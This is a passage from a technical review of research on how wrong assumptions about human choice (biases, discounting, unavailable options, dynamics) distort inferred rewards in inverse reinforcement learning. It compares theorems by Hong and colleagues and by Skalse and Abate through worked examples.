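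Part of the damage may come from overconfidence. Chan and colleagues fixed the assumed β at 10, and in the experiments on setting β, a value that is too high does more harm than one that is too low. A learner that assumes β = 0 never updates its prior, so a low enough β would have limited the loss, though the learner would also have learned less.

Inference was often much better with an approximate model of the bias than with a model of noisy choice. In many cases it was enough to assume the right kind of bias, even if the assumed strength was wrong. Inference was still better than under noisy choice when the person planned a fixed number of steps ahead and the learner assumed steep discounting, or the other way round.

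### Mistakes that give preferences away

Chan and colleagues found that when the learner knew the bias exactly and had enough data, every bias except distorted gains and losses was more informative than optimal behaviour at one or more strengths. They had expected optimal behaviour to be the most informative. Strong optimism did best over 30 steps, followed by the "illusion of control" with n = 0.1. This setting is the reverse of that illusion, since the person treats an 80% chance as 53%.

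A driving simulation shows why a bias can make preferences easier to infer. A driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, which has two slower cars in it, without losing speed. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between the two cars whether she cares a lot about speed or only a little. If she plans three or five steps ahead, she still merges when she cares only a little about speed, but she goes off the road to overtake the car in front when she cares a lot. Her driving therefore depends much more on her preference when she plans fewer steps ahead.

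| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Probability of the true preference that gives this loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The learner was choosing between four possible weights on speed, so it would get 25% by guessing. A second inference method also recovered the weights better from short-sighted drivers, but its search started from the true weights, which makes that result less impressive.

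Noise can help in the same way, since a diner's slips show how strong her preference is. This extra information matters mainly when circumstances change. As Chan and colleagues point out, an assistant that only has to act in the same situation could simply copy an optimal person.

The comparison with optimal behaviour used the best strength of each bias, and many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so these results don't mean that biased people are generally easier to understand. The benefit also depends on a precise model of the bias. All the choosers were simulated, because experimenters can't assign a bias to a person or check an inferred reward against the person's real one. Chan and colleagues suggest teaching people to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly so that robots learn more from them, but they leave this to future user studies.

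### Options she didn't have

A learner can correctly model how a person chooses but be wrong about which options the person had. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 paper by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, which showed that this mistake can be catastrophic. The harm depends on how the learner gets the options wrong.

Suppose the diner chooses from dishes A, B and C, but the learner doesn't know about C and sees only the evenings when she orders A or B. Under the noisy-choice model, the ratio of A to B doesn't depend on what else is on the menu, so the learner still infers the right gap between them. It finds out nothing about C, but it doesn't come to believe anything false. (If C were a decoy that made A look better, this would no longer hold.)

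Now suppose C is sold out every evening but the learner treats it as available. The diner orders A seven times, B three times and C never. Let β be 1 and let A be worth 0.85 more to her than B. The learner initially gives equal probability to C being worth 1 more to her than A and 1 less. After ten dinners, the learner's probability that she prefers C to A is about 1 in 4,300. Each further dinner lowers that probability, even if C is her favourite dish.

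### A small difference in the wrong place

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the choice model can cause only a small error in the inferred reward. Their learner describes the reward by one or more parameters θ, such as the weight on speed, and picks the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable. They measured the error in the choice model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the person's real choice probabilities from the assumed ones, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred θ.

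Their first theorem is discouraging. It concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a dial. Take any assumed choice model, any set of demonstrations and any ε above zero. There is then some way a person could choose for which all of the following hold:

- Her choices diverge from the assumed model by less than ε, in every state and for every reward.
- Each action she demonstrated is the likeliest one in its state, given her true reward.
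- The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

The factor of a half can't be right in general. If the inferred θ is in the middle of its range, the true θ is at most half the range away, so the squared error is at most a quarter of its maximum, though an error of that size is still large.

The proof adds a tiny quirk to the person's behaviour exactly where the data are. Suppose someone sets a heating dial once, near the top, and the learner infers that she likes warmth. In fact she likes the cold, but she is oddly attracted to a band around that exact setting, a trillionth of the dial's width. Within the band, her probability density is a million times what the model assumes for someone who likes the cold. She would land there only about once in a million times, so her behaviour as a whole is almost exactly what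 the model predicts. But the learner's only observation falls in the band, so it underestimates by that same factor how likely she was to choose the setting it saw.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because someone would have to design the quirk after seeing the data, and the person choosing would have to favour one setting while avoiding others right next to it.

### A bound on the error

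Their second theorem gives a guarantee:

average of |θ_inferred − θ_true|² ≤ (2/c) · average divergence

The average on the left is over the data sets the person might produce, and the one on the right is over the states she visits, with the divergence measured at her true reward. The theorem holds when exactly one θ best explains the data under the true choice model and both the true and the assumed choice probabilities are strongly log-concave in θ, with a constant c above zero.

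Strong log-concavity means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, bends downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. The curve can therefore have only one peak, so once the action starts to become less likely as θ increases, it can't become more likely again.

With unlimited data, the learner moves θ from its true value to the value that fits her behaviour best. Because of the curvature, moving θ a distance d to the best fit improves the fit by at least c·d²/2. The improvement can't exceed the divergence at the true reward, since a divergence can't fall below zero. This gives the bound that d² is at most 2/c times that divergence. The argument requires only the assumed model to be log-concave, and a designer can check that.

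Suppose the diner's true gap between A and B is 0.85, but a habit adds 0.25 to her log odds of ordering A. She orders it 75% of the time, while a noisy-choice model with β = 1 and no habit predicts 70%. The divergence is about 0.006. If the learner considers gaps between −2 and 2, c is about 0.105, and the theorem limits the error to 0.34. The learner actually infers a gap of 1.10, an error of 0.25. Because the theorem bounds the squared error, the divergence has to fall to a quarter of its value to halve the limit on the error.

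The condition can fail even for noisy choice. In a small grid example from Hong and colleagues, going up leads to the better of two prizes, worth θ and 10 − θ. Going up is best only when θ is below 4 or above 6. Someone who goes up may therefore have a very low θ or a very high one, and a slight change in the assumed model could switch the best fit from one to the other.

Hong and colleagues also derived limits on the divergence when the person discounts too steeply or misunderstands what her actions do. For a wrong discount factor, the limit is

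2·(number of actions)·R_max·|γ₁ − γ₂| / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)]

where R_max is the largest possible reward. The limit shrinks in proportion to the mistake, but it can be very loose. With five actions, a maximum reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it is 500. That is practically useless in their grid worlds, where the squared error in the reward can't exceed 9.

### Grid worlds, a lunar lander and ten people

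The errors in their experiments were much smaller than these limits. In three grid worlds, simulated people could walk a dangerous path to a goal with an unknown reward or stop at a nearer place worth 1. They had a 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction. Some underestimated this chance, and others discounted the future too steeply. The learner assumed that people chose noisily but had neither bias. In all three grids, the error in the inferred reward was small when the divergence was small, and it grew as the divergence grew.

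Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in the game Lunar Lander, where the unknown parameter was the position of the landing pad. One group of simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines would push the craft. Another group was still learning to fly, which doesn't correspond to any simple change in the Bellman update.

Hong and colleagues also collected landings from ten people and trained a single network to imitate them. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's choice model started as a near-optimal pilot, and the researchers gradually mixed in the imitation network. The closer the model came to the network, the more accurately the learner inferred where the pad was.

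This is an encouraging but limited test on human data. The network averaged ten people into one, and the learner inferred the network's goal rather than any individual's. The learner also had to find only a single number. Mixing in the right answer guarantees that the choice model improves in the right direction, whereas a researcher who corrects one bias may leave others in place.

### Measuring the error by rankings

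Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring the error by the distance between the true and inferred parameters. If one diner prefers dish A to dish B by 1 and another prefers it by 100, they rank the dishes the same way despite the large difference between the two gaps. Gaps of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but give opposite rankings.

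Their distance depends on how two reward functions rank all possible policies in a given environment. Three kinds of change leave this ranking as it was:

- multiplying all rewards by the same positive number;
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average;
- potential shaping, which pays some reward earlier or later and adjusts the amount for discounting.

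To compare two reward functions, we first replace each with the smallest one that differs from it only by the last two kinds of change. We then scale both to length 1 and take half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate say unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart, but the formula gives 0.71 for two at right angles. A small distance guarantees that a policy chosen with one reward function loses little under the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

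Now let f be the choice model that the learner assumes and g the way the person really chooses. Each turns a reward function into a policy. The assumed model is ε-robust to this error if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
3. Every policy that g can produce, f can produce too.
4. f and g are not the same.

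The first condition is the most important. A person with reward R₂ follows the policy g(R₂), and with unlimited data the learner infers some R₁ for which f(R₁) = g(R₂). The second condition rules out models that work only by luck, and the third ensures that the observed behaviour is always possible under f.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) had already used a stricter version, in which the inferred reward had to be exactly right in some respect. If the learner must rank all policies correctly, the noisy-choice model tolerates a wrong β and no other error. If the learner only needs to get the best policies right, the model tolerates much more, provided that the person takes every action with nonzero probability and, in every state, takes the best actions with the highest probability. The coffee shopper who pays full price every morning breaks this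 rule. The assumption that people always choose optimally tolerates no errors.

### Slightly wrong behaviour, slightly wrong parameters

Skalse and Abate showed in 2024 that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking, although in 2023 they had expected it to lead to one.

The first of these concerns small perturbations. A real chooser is a δ-perturbation of the assumed model if, for every reward function, her policy is within δ of the one the model predicts. Skalse and Abate proved that a model is ε-robust to all δ-perturbations that satisfy the third condition above if and only if any two reward functions more than ε apart lead to policies more than δ apart. They also proved that no continuous model, including noisy choice, has this property for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. The proof assumes that the candidate reward functions include all those of some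 fixed length, and that policies with nearly equal probabilities count as close.

Suppose dish A is worth 10.01 and dish B is worth 10, or the other way round. With β = 1, the diner orders A 50.25% of the time in the first case and 49.75% in the second. A tiny error in the predicted behaviour can therefore lead to inferring the wrong reward function, which ranks the dishes in the opposite order. Fixing the length of the reward function doesn't prevent this, because both reward functions have the same length, and nearly all of it comes from the 10 that the dishes share.

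The theorem no longer applies if the learner can rule out near-indifference. If the diner prefers one dish by at least 0.5, she orders it at least 62% of the time, so an error of a few percentage points can't reverse the ranking.

The second result is that a choice model isn't ε-robust for any ε below 0.5 if its assumed discount factor differs at all from the real one. This applies to any choice model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping, including optimal and noisy choice with exponential discounting, and it holds whichever discount factor one uses to compare the rewards. The environment only needs to have at least one state where different actions have different consequences.

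To see how this can happen, suppose a woman can go straight home, which is worth 0, or visit a friend on the way. The first leg of the detour has a reward of a and the second a reward of b. She discounts by 0.90 per step, but the learner assumes 0.91. From how often she takes the detour, it infers that

a + 0.91·b = 1

The values a = 1 and b = 0 satisfy this, but so do a = −181 and b = 200. With her real discount factor, the detour is worth 1 under the first pair and −1 under the second. If the learner selects the second pair, it will infer that she would be better off going straight home.

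The third result concerns errors in the assumed dynamics, the rules for where actions lead. It covers any choice model whose predictions stay the same when reward moves between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. If the assumed dynamics differ from the real ones anywhere, such a model isn't ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, whichever dynamics one uses for the comparison.

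Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid, where someone who tries to go right is equally likely to move straight right, up and right, or down and right. One reward function might give her 1 for each of these moves, and another might give her −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Trying to go right earns her an average of 1 under both, so we can't tell them apart from her behaviour on the slippery grid. If she never slipped, going right would earn her 1 under the first and −1 under the second.

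With unlimited data, a wrong constant β still does no harm in this framework, since it only rescales the rewards.

### Why the two theories disagree

The theorems don't contradict each other, because they use different distances and assumptions.

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between rewards | Squared difference in parameters | Difference in how they rank policies |
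| Several rewards fit the data equally well | Excluded by assumption | Allowed |
| Effect of the reward on behaviour | Strongly log-concave | No such condition |
| What a guarantee must cover | The average over data sets | Every pair of candidate rewards |

For the nearly indifferent diner, the size of the error depends on how distance is measured. Hong and colleagues would count confusing a gap of 0.01 with one of −0.01 as a tiny error, while Skalse and Abate would count it as the largest possible one. If the scale of the reward means something, the first view seems right, since an assistant that orders the wrong dish leaves her only 0.01 worse off. But her orders are also consistent with her caring a lot and choosing very erratically, in which case the mistake matters.

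The detour example shows why the other assumptions matter. If the learner raises b by 100 and lowers a by 91, its predictions don't change, so the probability of the data is flat in that direction. This makes c zero, and the guarantee from Hong and colleagues doesn't apply. In their experiments, the learner had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, so it couldn't offset a change in one number with a change in another.

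The pessimistic example also depends on implausible rewards. A penalty of 181 and a bonus of 200 have to cancel almost exactly to leave a detour worth 1. If no reward can be larger than 10, the error in the detour's value is at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidate rewards may avoid some of their results, as long as the true reward is still a candidate. In their 2023 paper's example, each candidate rewards only a single transition. A wrong discount factor then does no harm because it doesn't affect which policies are best, but few human preferences are that simple.

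So the optimistic theory applies to problems with a few unknowns that the data can determine, and the pessimistic one applies to problems where almost any reward function is possible. Learning what people want in general seems closer to the second kind of problem.

### What this means for better choice models

If the conditions of Hong and colleagues hold, improving a choice model makes the inferred preferences more accurate, even if the model remains imperfect. But a more realistic model isn't always closer to a person's behaviour. Suppose the diner's habit adds 0.25 to the log odds of ordering A, and A's place at the bottom of the menu subtracts 0.25. These effects cancel, so the plain noisy-choice model infers the right gap. A model that includes the habit but not the menu puts the gap 0.25 too low.

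According to Skalse and Abate, even a learner with a better choice model needs limits on what people can plausibly want, or evidence from other sources. They recommend examining inferred rewards before relying on them, and developing algorithms that allow for errors in the choice model or the reward.

With either approach, a good fit doesn't show that the choice model is right. Hong and colleagues' bound uses the divergence at the true reward, which the learner doesn't know. In the example with the 75% habit, the wrong model fits the diner's orders perfectly with the gap raised to 1.10. The same caution applies to Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, where a single score for each language model fitted the votes almost as well as possible.

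Testing for this kind of error requires independent evidence of what people value, such as the separate rankings of voting districts that De Peuter and colleagues used in 2024. In that study, better choice models improved a learner's inferences about real people, but choosing between the models by their predictions alone would have led to less accurate utilities.
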